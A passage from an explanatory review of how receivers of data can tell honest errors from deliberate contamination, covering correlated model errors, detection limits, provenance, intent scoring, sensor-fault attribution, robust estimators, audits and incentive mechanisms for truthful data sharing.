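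Numerical answers have the same problem, even though the receiver can average them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in rough estimates of quantities. By Kohli's formula, 30 such estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

A vote can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

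Voting can't find the right answer if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model of the kind Li and Hai use, fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models, predicted only about 2%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. The middle row of the table may therefore be too optimistic for large groups.

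Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. If their errors have correlation r, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 8% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgments from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models'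 individual error rates mattered as much as the correlation between their errors.

Selecting models by how differently they behave has brought small improvements. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen for diversity with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, they gave 9.0 per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but there the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

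Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A receiver can ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so the check doesn't detect their errors.

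## Telling the cause from the data

A receiver that finds errors in its data may want to know whether someone put them there on purpose. If deliberate errors follow the same distribution as honest ones, no test on the data can distinguish them. A test that flags 5% of honest sources will also flag 5% of malicious ones.

If the distributions differ, the total variation distance between them limits how well any test can do. Let a be the probability that the test flags the data when the errors are honest, and b the probability when they are deliberate. The false-alarm rate is a and the miss rate is 1 − b, so together they come to 1 − (b − a). By definition, b − a can't exceed the total variation distance, so

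false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this and shows which test reaches the limit. That test flags the data whenever they are at least as probable under deliberate error as under honest error.

Suppose honest reports are normally distributed around the truth with standard deviation σ, and a malicious source adds 0.5σ to each of its reports. For a single report, the total variation distance between the honest and malicious distributions is about 0.20, so the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 0.80. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test catches the malicious source about 13% of the time.

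### How much harm an imitator can do

An attacker who imitates honest error perfectly will escape every test, but will do no more harm on average than honest error would. An imperfect imitator can do more harm, but the total variation distance between the attacker's data and data with honest errors limits how much. If that distance is 0.1 and bad data can cost the receiver at most $10,000, the attacker can raise the expected cost by at most 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the receiver will catch this attacker at most 15% of the time. To exceed the $1,000 limit, the attacker has to increase the distance, which makes better tests possible.

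This is little comfort if honest error is itself very harmful. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAVAGE, a program that searches for the most damaging errors that could plausibly occur in real data. It chooses which kinds of record to corrupt and how, for example by deleting the repayment histories of the borrowers most likely to default, then retrains the whole system to measure the damage. Corrupting about 5% of the data this way did far more harm than random errors.

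Real errors often follow patterns in the rest of the data. Zhu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables. In 91% of the columns, the other columns predicted very accurately which values were missing. An attacker who imitates realistic errors can therefore do much more damage than one who has to imitate random noise.

An attacker can also copy the worst honest fault instead of a typical one. Suppose one honest source in 1,000 mixes up its units, and an attacker sends figures with the same error. Flagging every source that makes this error would catch the attacker and only 0.1% of honest sources. But if fewer than one source in 1,000 is malicious, most of the flagged sources will be honest.

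### Testing whether labels fit a noise model

Random errors allow much better estimates than adversarial ones, so a receiver would like to check that errors are random before relying on that assumption. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient way to do this for labelled data. It covers rules that label an example by whether a weighted sum of its d features is positive or negative. The features should vary like independent standard normal draws, and the labels should have Massart noise, meaning that each label's chance of being flipped is below a fixed ceiling.

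Testing the noise directly is impossible. It would require an estimate of the flip rate for every possible example, but no example ever appears twice. Goel and colleagues instead test only what matters for learning. Their procedure either rejects the data or accepts them and returns a rule, with two guarantees that hold with high probability:

- If it accepts, the rule's error rate on the data is within τ of the best possible for a rule of this kind. This is true for any data, including data an attacker has chosen.
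- If the features are normal and the labels have Massart noise, it accepts.

The procedure first runs an existing learning method to get a candidate rule. Suppose this rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rival rule differs from it on 10% of the examples. If the candidate's apparent mistakes are spread evenly, then where the two rules differ, the labels match the rival on 3% of all examples and the candidate on 7%. The rival's error rate is therefore four percentage points higher. A rival can do better only if the candidate's apparent mistakes are concentrated where the two rules differ.

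There are too many rivals to check one by one, so the procedure cuts the data into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and averages products of features within each strip. These averages show whether the mistakes are too concentrated for any rival to be clearly better. Massart noise can leave some regions with fewer mistakes than the ceiling allows, so the procedure checks the mistakes only for an excess.

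The running time is polynomial in d and 1/τ, provided the ceiling is a fixed amount below one half. The best known methods that assume nothing about the labels take about d^(1/τ²) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is d¹⁰⁰ for τ = 0.1. A receiver can therefore try the fast procedure first and use a slower one only if the fast one rejects the data.

The rules in that paper split normally distributed data into two equal halves, which doesn't suit a problem where only 5% of emails are spam. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) extended the result to unequal splits in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*. Their running time grows faster than any polynomial as τ and the smaller share shrink together, but there is evidence that even learning without a test requires this. They also give evidence that testing adds to the running time, because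 the exponent of d has to grow roughly like 1/(1−2c)², where c is the ceiling on the flip rate. Raising c from 30% to 45% increases this expression from about 6 to 100.

Testing becomes hard when every label flips with probability one half. Learning is then trivial, because the labels are coin tosses and every rule is wrong half the time. But before accepting the data, the procedure has to make sure that no rule does noticeably better than 50%. Goel and colleagues show that there are datasets that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses, even though a hidden rule predicts their labels better than chance. Their proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem widely used in cryptography, is hard to solve. Someone who knows the hidden rule could therefore produce labels that pass for pure noise in any fast test.

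A dishonest source can pass such a test. Massart noise allows for an attacker who gets access to a random 20% of the labels and chooses which of them to flip. An attacker who controls all the labels can make up a rule and label every email accordingly. These labels fit the attacker's rule perfectly, so by the test's standard they contain no noise. The procedure accepts them and returns something close to the attacker's rule, which is the best fit to the data.

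Failing the test doesn't show adversarial contamination either. The features of real emails rarely follow a bell curve, and this alone can make the test reject the data. An honest labelling model that mislabels most newsletters also violates the Massart condition.

### What provenance adds

Provenance is a reliable record of which source supplied which data. It lets a receiver test each source's reports as a group, separately from other sources' reports.

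Suppose ten of 100 reports are 0.5σ too high, and the receiver later learns the true value, for example by buying the part. It checks whether the reports were too high on average, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate. The average of all 100 has a standard error of 0.1σ, and the ten bad reports raise it by only 0.05σ, or half a standard error. The test flags an average more than 1.645 standard errors above the truth, so it detects the shift with probability

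Φ(0.5 − 1.645) ≈ 13%.

This is the same as for a single report from a known malicious source. The other 99 reports add nothing.

If the receiver knows that the ten reports share a source, it can average them separately. Their average has a standard error of σ/√10, or about 0.32σ, so a shift of 0.5σ is 1.58 standard errors. The test now detects it with probability

Φ(1.58 − 1.645) ≈ 47%.

Without provenance, it would take 1,000 reports, 100 of them shifted, to do as well.

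The 47% figure applies if the receiver already suspects this source. If the 100 reports come from ten sources and any of them could be bad, testing each at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least one of the nine honest sources 37% of the time. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the receiver can test each source at 0.5%, but then it catches the bad source only 16% of the time. The receiver can make up for this drop with more reports from each source.

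| Reports from each source | Chance of detection, one suspect | Chance of detection, ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 16% |
| 20 | 72% | 37% |
| 40 | 94% | 72% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The record has to show who controls each source, not just which account sent a report. If an attacker sends one report from each of ten accounts, the receiver can only use the test on all 100 reports, which has a 13% chance of detection. The receiver also needs the true value or a good substitute, such as the median of the other sources, provided they don't share an error.

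Wikipedia's developers use repetition in a similar way. Their program ORES gives each edit one score for how likely it is to be damaging and another for how likely it is that the editor meant well. In Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies*, Halfaker, who worked on ORES, suggests that an editor with a run of bad scores is probably a vandal, while one with a few bad scores among many good ones is probably a well-meaning contributor.

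However, repetition can show that a source is biased but not whether the bias is deliberate. A thermometer that left the factory reading 0.5σ too high produces the same reports as a malicious source that adds 0.5σ, and a new editor who has misunderstood a rule can make many bad edits in a row. Suppose honest sources have permanent offsets, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, and a malicious source adds 0.5σ to its own offset. Even with unlimited reports from every source, a test that flags 5% of honest sources catches only 26% of malicious ones.

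To infer intent from bias, the receiver needs a pattern that honest faults rarely produce. A seller whose prices are accurate for small orders and too high for large ones is more suspicious than one whose prices are always 2% too high. But a bug in the seller's bulk-discount program could produce the same pattern.

### Scoring the intent behind an error

Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025), in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, propose giving each error a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be deliberate. They are interested in records about people, such as loan and job applications, and leave out attacks meant to ruin a whole system. Their taxonomy has six kinds of manipulation:

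| Kind | Who or what it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-targeted perturbation | One person | An applicant overstates their income |
| Fairness-triggered masking | One person | An applicant hides their ethnicity to avoid discrimination |
| Information obfuscation | One person | A user enters a false age for privacy |
| Individual discrimination | One person | An insider lowers a colleague's performance rating |
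| Collective manipulation | A group | Employees agree to overstate their hours to qualify for promotion |
| Group discrimination | A group | Someone with access to all records lowers a group's education levels |

Many of these are cases of self-interested misreporting rather than adversarial contamination.

The score would be a weighted sum of nine signals. Four concern motive and effect: how much the field matters to the model, whether people have a reason to falsify it, whether the error changes the decision, and whether it moves the person towards a group that gets better outcomes. A fifth is the smallest change that would have altered the decision, since a strategic change is often just large enough to do so. The other four are how rare the value is, how close it is to the true one, whether it agrees with other records, and whether the field is socially sensitive, like race or gender.

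Which field is wrong is also a clue to the cause. Applicants can easily overstate their income or working hours, but they normally can't change a tax number or credit score that comes from an official system, so an error in one of those fields is more likely to be a processing fault.

Abdelmaksoud and colleagues argue that neither the size of an error nor its effect is enough to establish intent. They altered records in a well-known census dataset and tested them on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Swapping two digits turned a capital gain of 2,635 into 6,235 and changed the prediction, although the error looks like a typing mistake. Changing one person's occupation from protective services to technical support also changed the prediction. In a third record, they raised a school leaver's education to a doctorate and changed the country from Mexico to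 the United States, but the prediction stayed the same. Someone who submitted that third record may still have been trying to deceive the model.

Similar errors across a group are ambiguous too. People from the same region may misread a question in the same way, and a program looking for coordinated manipulation could mistake their errors for it.

The larger difficulty is that real datasets don't record why someone entered a wrong value, so there is no ground truth for training or checking the score. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues plan to insert errors themselves and label each as natural or strategic. This would test whether the score can recognise their idea of a strategic error, which may differ from what real applicants do. The paper is a research plan and has no results yet. They also acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the data can imitate natural errors closely enough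 to defeat most of the signals.

A wrong score could also hurt honest people. If an applicant earns just under a lending threshold and accidentally types a figure above it, most of the signals would count against them, because the error is in an important field, has a large effect, and is one they had an obvious incentive to make.

### Sensor faults and attacks

Engineers can test attribution more directly because they can simulate faults and attacks and know which is which. Many systems don't attempt attribution, though. The *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) notes that researchers on vehicle networks often define faulty and malicious participants separately, but the detection methods it covers look for incorrect messages from either.

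Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, measured how well a program can identify the cause. They simulated a site with four oil wells and 15 instruments for pressure, temperature and flow. An instrument wore out in some of the simulated three-day episodes, heat or dust distorted the readings in others, and an attacker altered them in the rest. The program had a model of the site's physics, including the rule that the flows from the four wells must add up to the flow in the pipe they feed. A classifier used the readings' departures from these relationships to estimate the probability of each cause.

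| True cause | Detected | Median delay | Correct cause at the alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

Attacks were the easiest to detect but the hardest to identify, because they set off the alarm when the program still had little evidence, and their first signs looked like a fault. Waiting six hours made them much easier to identify.

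The program nearly always identified stuck sensors as faults and replays of old readings as attacks once enough evidence had built up. It did much worse on two other cases. Over the six-hour stretches in which the error was large enough to see, it gave the right cause only 48% of the time for a drifting sensor and 57% for an attacker slowly raising one sensor's readings. The simulator makes these two cases statistically similar, so no program could separate them reliably.

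A physical model of how the instruments should relate helped the classifier most. It raised the average score across causes from about 0.58 with the raw readings alone to about 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Information about which instruments shared a network gateway, a form of provenance, added less than 0.01, although 70% of the attacks hit several sensors on one gateway. The physical model may already have exposed most of those attacks.

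Attribution failed against an attacker who knew the physics. This attacker changed seven sensors together so that the readings still nearly satisfied the physical relationships between them. The program detected a problem in 45% of these attacks, compared with about 8% by chance, but identified only 2% as attacks. The detections probably came from a mistake by the simulated attacker, who ignored how slowly temperatures change.

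The program also failed when Aljumaily and colleagues moved it to a new simulated site without adjusting the physics model. It then labelled every alarm an attack, including those caused by faults. Refitting the model to 60 normal episodes from the new site fixed this. Real sites would differ in more ways than the simulated ones, and the study used no field data. The classifier also learned from 800 labelled episodes, while a real operator may never have recorded a confirmed attack.

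In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that physical measurements alone are not enough to tell faults from attacks, partly because examples of failures are scarce. They study systems that control solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. Their method starts from a suspicious measurement and traces it through the control program's code to find which inputs could have affected it and which commands it affected. It then compares the logs along that path with patterns typical of faults and of different attacks.

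Logs can distinguish a worn sensor from an attack even when both produce identical readings, because a worn sensor doesn't overwrite a program's memory, as an attack can. In terms of total variation, the logs add data whose distribution differs between the two causes. But an attacker who can edit the logs can remove that difference. Ahsan and colleagues tried the method on five case studies, which are too few to estimate an error rate. One was designed to show how the method can reach the wrong conclusion.

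### When few sources are malicious

A test with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the sources it flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sources are malicious, and a test detects 90% of malicious sources with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 9 malicious sources and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged sources are malicious.

The test is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a source than when it does. Only one of the roughly 941 unflagged sources is malicious. The false-alarm rate would have to be 0.9% or lower for at least half of the flagged sources to be malicious.

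Wikipedia's tool, ORES, has the same problem. According to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, ORES can find 95% of good-faith edits and is right 99.8% of the time when it calls an edit good faith. The discussion doesn't give its accuracy for bad-faith edits. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 edits are in bad faith. ORES would then call about 933 edits good faith, two of them wrongly. Of the other 67, 49 would be in good faith and only 18 in bad faith.

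Identifying honest mistakes with confidence was also difficult. Halfak (2017), in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*, investigated why a filter for damaging edits by well-meaning newcomers found nothing. The filter used thresholds at which predictions of damage were right at least 60% of the time and predictions of good faith 99.5% of the time, and no edits met both. With looser thresholds, the filter found edits, and 19 of the 30 that Halfak checked were damaging in some way.

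Retesting flagged sources can help, but only if honest sources fail by chance. In the example with 1,000 sources, a second independent test would flag about 8 of the 9 malicious sources and 2 or 3 of the 50 honest ones, so 77% of the sources that failed twice would be malicious. If the 50 honest sources failed because they are miscalibrated, they would all fail again, and the share would still be only about 14%.

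## Choosing one treatment or two

A receiver with suspect data first has to decide how to get a result from it, usually before anyone knows why some of the reports are wrong. Later it has to decide what to do about the sources of those reports. The cause of an error matters little for the first decision but a great deal for the second.

### Computing a result now

Suppose that the 100 reports are either all clean or include ten that are 10σ too high. The expected squared error is a convenient way to compare estimators because it combines an estimate's shift with its random scatter. On clean data, it is 0.010σ² for the mean and about 0.016σ² for the median, so using the median costs an extra 0.006σ². With the ten bad reports, it is about 1.01σ² for the mean and 0.04σ² for the median, so using the median saves 0.97σ². If p is the chance that the ten bad reports are present, the median is the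 better choice when

0.97p > 0.006(1−p),

which means when p is above about 0.6%.

Attacks and bugs count equally toward p. A 0.4% chance of an attack and a 0.3% chance of a shared conversion bug together justify using the median, although neither would alone.

The threshold depends heavily on how wrong the ten reports are.

| The ten bad reports | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the median | Median is better if the chance exceeds |
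|---|---|---|---|
| All at +2σ | 0.049σ² | 0.037σ² | 32% |
| All at +3σ | 0.099σ² | 0.037σ² | 8% |
| All at +10σ | 1.01σ² | 0.037σ² | 0.6% |
| All at +100σ | 100σ² | 0.037σ² | 0.006% |
| Scattered around the truth, spread of 10σ | 0.109σ² | 0.019σ² | 6% |

If the bad reports are less than about 1.7σ too high, the mean is better than the median even when they are certain to be present. More data lowers the threshold probability of contamination above which the median is better. With 10,000 reports, a tenth of them 10σ too high if there is contamination, the threshold is 0.006%, because the median's extra variance on clean data is only a hundredth of what it is with 100 reports.

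Better robust estimators also lower the threshold. On clean data, the Huber-type estimator with 10% more maximum bias than the median has an expected squared error only about 0.0015σ² above the mean's. With ten reports at +10σ, it does as well as the median because its smaller scatter makes up for its larger shift. It beats the mean once p exceeds about 0.15%, though the receiver has to know σ. For the trimmed mean that discards ten reports from each end, the threshold is about 0.06%, and the median beats that trimmed mean only if p is above about 20%. A receiver therefore needs only a very rough idea of p to rule out the ordinary mean.

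### When caution is expensive

Caution does little harm in this example, but it can do much more elsewhere. Taking the median, for instance, made a shared model much less accurate when honest workers had different digits. When invoices are mostly wrong, a receiver can recover the prices if it can assume the errors are oblivious, but not if it has to allow for every kind of error.

The thermometer example shows how to weigh the two. Suppose a tenth of 100,000 readings are wrong. The median may then be off by 0.14σ. If the wrong readings jitter like the correct ones, the estimate that removes the jitter is within about 0.06σ of the truth. If they don't, that estimate, kept within 0.14σ of the median, may be off by 0.28σ. If the receiver squares these worst-case errors and weights them by probability, it should use the more precise estimate unless the chance that the wrong readings jitter differently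 is above about a fifth. An engineer who built the sensors may well be confident enough to use that estimate, but someone collecting readings from strangers shouldn't be.

Filters for training data can also discard too much. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to remove poisoned images from a training set. Against hidden triggers, only one alternative stopped clearly more attacks than the paper's own method, and it discarded so much data that the trained model's accuracy fell below 50%. The benefit of caution can also be uncertain. According to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), it is an open question whether the median and the trimmed mean keep their guarantees when many participants train a large language model together.

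### Correcting a source or excluding it

Correction is most valuable for constant errors. If ten honest systems share a bug that adds 10σ, the receiver can subtract 10σ and use their reports, or ask the owner to fix the bug. If an honest source is unbiased but has a spread of 10σ, the receiver can give its reports a hundredth of the usual weight, but ten such reports then count for a tenth of a clean one, which is hardly different from dropping them.

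A hostile source reacts to the correction. If the receiver subtracts 10σ, the source can start sending reports that are 20σ too high. The receiver needs good records to tell whether its source is hostile or honestly mistaken. The essay on Schneier on Security recommends digital signatures that make data traceable, along with reliable logs and audit trails.

Suppose the receiver uses the median and has corrected a fault in ten of its 100 sources, and one company runs all ten. Without those ten, the squared error is 0.0175σ². Readmitting them lowers it to 0.0157σ² if the company is honest but raises it to 0.037σ² if the company is hostile and changes its tactics. Readmitting them is worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below about 8%. If the chance is 15%, as it was for flagged sources in an earlier example, the receiver does better without the ten sources.

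Another argument for excluding unreliable sources whatever their motive is that exclusion accuses nobody of bad intent, so attackers gain nothing by disguising their errors as accidents. It also gives honest sources a reason to be careful and to make up for mistakes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) describes an eBay buyer who, after an accidental mix-up, received a check for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment.

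But the calculation depends on the other 90 sources measuring the same thing. If the receiver excludes the only children's hospital, it loses data that no other source can replace. An honest source that expects exclusion may also hide a fault it would otherwise have reported. And exclusion can harm honest sources more than attackers, because an attacker can open a new account, while a hospital can't easily change its name.

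Friedman and Resnick analyse what happens when people can freely take new identities. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains one point. A member who cheats a cooperating partner gains two, and the partner loses one. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each identity, but a cheat can take a new identity and start again with no record.

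The community can discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cooperating with established members who don't cooperate in return. A newcomer then loses one point instead of earning one in that meeting. Starting over therefore leaves a member two points worse off, while cheating gains only one extra point, so members who are likely to stay for another round lose more than they gain by cheating and starting over.

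If nobody ever made a mistake, the community could trust newcomers and punish them only when an established member had just misbehaved. But a few malicious members, or a small rate of honest mistakes, would keep triggering the punishment. Friedman and Resnick prove that in either case no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer. They suggest charging an entry fee to make new identities costly, though this also keeps out people with little to gain from joining. They also suggest certificates that can limit each person to one identity in a community without revealing who they are.

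### Checking a few reports thoroughly

A receiver can also limit the damage without diagnosing its cause. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) defines semi-verified learning, in which the receiver has a large dataset and a few reports verified to come from the clean distribution. An unknown fraction of the large dataset is clean. The rest may be biased, arbitrary or chosen by an adversary.

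List-decodable estimation returns a list of candidate answers, and the receiver uses the verified reports to choose from them. The number of verified reports the receiver needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

For example, suppose each candidate is a list of 10,000 prices. One is right, and the others are all at least 4σ away from it. The receiver averages k verified reports and picks the candidate nearest to the average. The chance that a given wrong candidate is nearer than the right one is at most Φ(−2√k), which is 2.3% for a single report. Three verified reports are enough to keep the total chance of a wrong choice below 1% with ten candidates, and five are enough with 1,000. These numbers don't depend on how many prices are in the list. Without the candidates, the receiver would have only the average of the five verified reports, which would typically be about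 45σ from the true price list.

But the result can't be more accurate than the best candidate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the final answers were rough too. It also notes that the best possible accuracy from combining trusted and untrusted data has been an open question.

Verification can also fail. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of poisoning attack. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and subtle changes to the picture. The study also tested five defences that rely on a set of supposedly clean examples, and all five failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

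Han and colleagues therefore use examples that experts have confirmed as poisoned, as well as confirmed clean ones. Their program flags a training image if it resembles the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. On a standard set of small photographs, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every attack that didn't use a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Even a handful of confirmed poisoned examples helped considerably, but experts have to find them first.

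### Random audits

A receiver can also recheck a random sample of reports as they come in. If it checks 5% of them and a source sends 60 false reports, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Audits can also provide the upper limit on ε that robust methods need and can't get from the reports alone. If inspectors find no errors in 200 randomly chosen reports, the receiver can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of all reports are wrong, assuming the inspectors never miss an error. If they miss 86% of the bad reports, the same result only limits ε to about 11%. The receiver also has to choose the sample after the reports arrive and keep auditing, or a source could behave well only while someone is checking.

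Audits can make lying unprofitable for a self-interested source. If an undetected lie earns $1 and the receiver checks 5% of reports, lies lose money on average when the penalty exceeds $19.

### Limiting each source's influence

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a limit on each source's influence that rises with its track record. For example, a recommender system might use other people's ratings to predict whether someone will like a film. When that person later rates the film, the system can measure how much each earlier rating improved or worsened its prediction. It then limits each rater's influence so that their next rating can't do more damage than the good they have done so far, plus a small allowance of c/n.

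An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c in net damage. If c is 1 and n is 100, a new account can do 0.01 units of damage. An account that has done 5 units of good can later do 5.01 units of damage, but the system is then only 0.01 units worse off than if the account had never existed. However, the limit covers only a rating's immediate effect on predictions, and a false rating may also distort later predictions.

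New honest raters have little influence at first, so the system loses some of their information. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with this guarantee must sometimes discard an amount of information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from one who guesses at random. The attackers in the proof only guess at random, so incompetent raters would make the loss unavoidable even if no one were malicious. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system has to discard all the information from raters.

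*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a way to limit the harm from each "malicious or incompetent" user when users decide whether to deal with one another. In its example, Alice can do Bob a favour that only sometimes benefits him. If Bob reports no benefit, he may have been unlucky, Alice may have lied about doing the favour, or Bob may be lying. Most users can't tell which happened.

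Christiano's protocol works without distinguishing honest error from adversarial contamination. Over k interactions per user, each additional bad user reduces the honest users' total payoff by at most on the order of k^(2/3) times the largest possible payoff. For 1,000 interactions, k^(2/3) is 100, and for a million it is 10,000, so the bound per interaction falls from a tenth of that payoff to a hundredth. This holds even if most users are dishonest, provided the system can verify identities. Christiano also proves that a loss of order √k per bad user is unavoidable, since honest users must lose that much to get enough information to identify one.

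### Making honesty the best strategy

Self-interested sources may also respond to incentives. In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023) consider organisations that all want to estimate the same mean and pay for each report they collect. Each wants to minimise its squared error plus its costs.

Suppose there are 25 organisations, σ is 1, and each organisation's loss is its squared error plus a collection cost of 0.0001 per report. An organisation working alone does best with 100 reports, for a loss of 0.02, half from error and half from collection. If all 25 collect 20 reports each and pool them, each organisation's loss falls to 0.004. But an organisation that collects nothing can still use the other 480 reports, and its loss is only 0.0021. Requiring everyone to submit 20 reports doesn't prevent this, because an organisation can make up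 20 numbers, receive the others' data and ignore its own fabrications.

Chen and colleagues' mechanism makes the quality of what a participant receives depend on what it sends. For groups of more than four, it treats each participant as follows:

1. It picks a random sample of the others' reports, here 20, and returns them unchanged.
2. It compares the average of this sample with the average of the participant's own submission.
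3. It adds random noise to all the other reports before returning them. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to the difference between the two averages.
4. It tells the participant how much noise it added, so that the participant can give the noisy reports the right weight.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the example. Each figure is squared error plus costs, for the worst possible true mean, when everyone else is honest.

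| What the participant does | Simple pooling | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Collects 20 reports and submits them | 0.0040 | 0.0074 |
| Collects 5 and makes up 15 | 0.0026 | at least 0.010 |
| Collects none and makes up 20 | 0.0021 | 0.050 |
| Works alone | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Under simple pooling, the participant gains by cheating. With the mechanism, the best strategy is to collect all 20 reports and submit them unaltered, because a participant can't match the others' average without collecting data. But honest participants also get noisy data, because even honest averages differ by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most twice the lowest possible.

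Comparing averages works for normally distributed data but can fail for other kinds. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions instead. Its method picks a random value from the other participants' data, then compares the share of one participant's data below that value with the share of the others' data below it. A large difference lowers that participant's reward. For text and images, the method applies this test to hundreds of numerical features computed by a neural network.

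In one test, a participant with 500 genuine questions added 500 imitations written by Llama 3.2, a small language model from 2024 with a billion parameters. The participant's average penalty score rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Simpler statistical tests also penalised these fakes, but they have not been proven to penalise cleverer ones. Current models could probably produce fakes much closer to the originals.

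All these comparisons depend on the other participants. Clinton and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy, exactly or approximately, only when everyone else is honest. If nobody else collects data, there is nothing to check a fabrication against, and *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that the best response is then to collect nothing either. Chen and colleagues note that participants could also all add the same constant to their reports and subtract it from their estimates, which the comparison wouldn't detect. For the same reason, it can't penalise an honest error that every participant shares.

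The rules also have to bind participants to what they report. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) studies exchanges in which participants first state how much data they are willing to collect. Honest statements are a stable outcome if the exchange holds participants to them. Otherwise, a participant can understate its amount so that others collect more, then collect more than it promised and benefit from both their extra data and its own.

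### Sources that want to do harm

Chen and colleagues' mechanism punishes false reports by returning worse data, which doesn't matter to someone who has no use for the data. It also passes the false reports on to other participants. Suppose one of the 25 participants sends 20 reports, each 100σ too high. More than half of the honest participants will have at least one of these in the sample used to check them. One such report shifts the sample's average by 5σ, so the mechanism treats the honest participant as a cheat and adds heavy noise to the rest of the data it returns to them.

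*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies sources that want to be accurate themselves and to make others less accurate, such as rival companies training a model together. Each company's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus λ times its own, so a larger λ means the company cares more about its own accuracy.

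If a server simply averages everyone's estimates, a company can add noise to its estimate and later subtract that noise from the average it gets back. Its rivals can't do this, so the noise hurts only them. Every company therefore has a reason to add more noise, and sharing becomes useless.

Dorner and colleagues propose fines for companies whose messages differ too much from the others'. If everyone is honest, the payments cancel out on average, so honest companies lose nothing by taking part. For estimating a mean, the server can instead send noisier results to companies it suspects of cheating. With suitable penalties, honesty becomes a stable outcome, and the companies learn almost as well as if they cooperated fully. Methods that treat some participants as fully malicious can't achieve this, because their error doesn't go to zero as more participants join.

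The improvement depends on knowing what the sources want. Noisier results deter a company only if it values its own accuracy enough, so they become useless as λ approaches zero. Fines can still deter a company that cares only about harming its rivals, if they exceed what the harm is worth to it. They don't deter an attacker who won't pay, can abandon the account, or values the damage more than any fine the server can collect. Against such an attacker, the receiver needs robust estimators and limits on influence, which work whatever the attacker wants.
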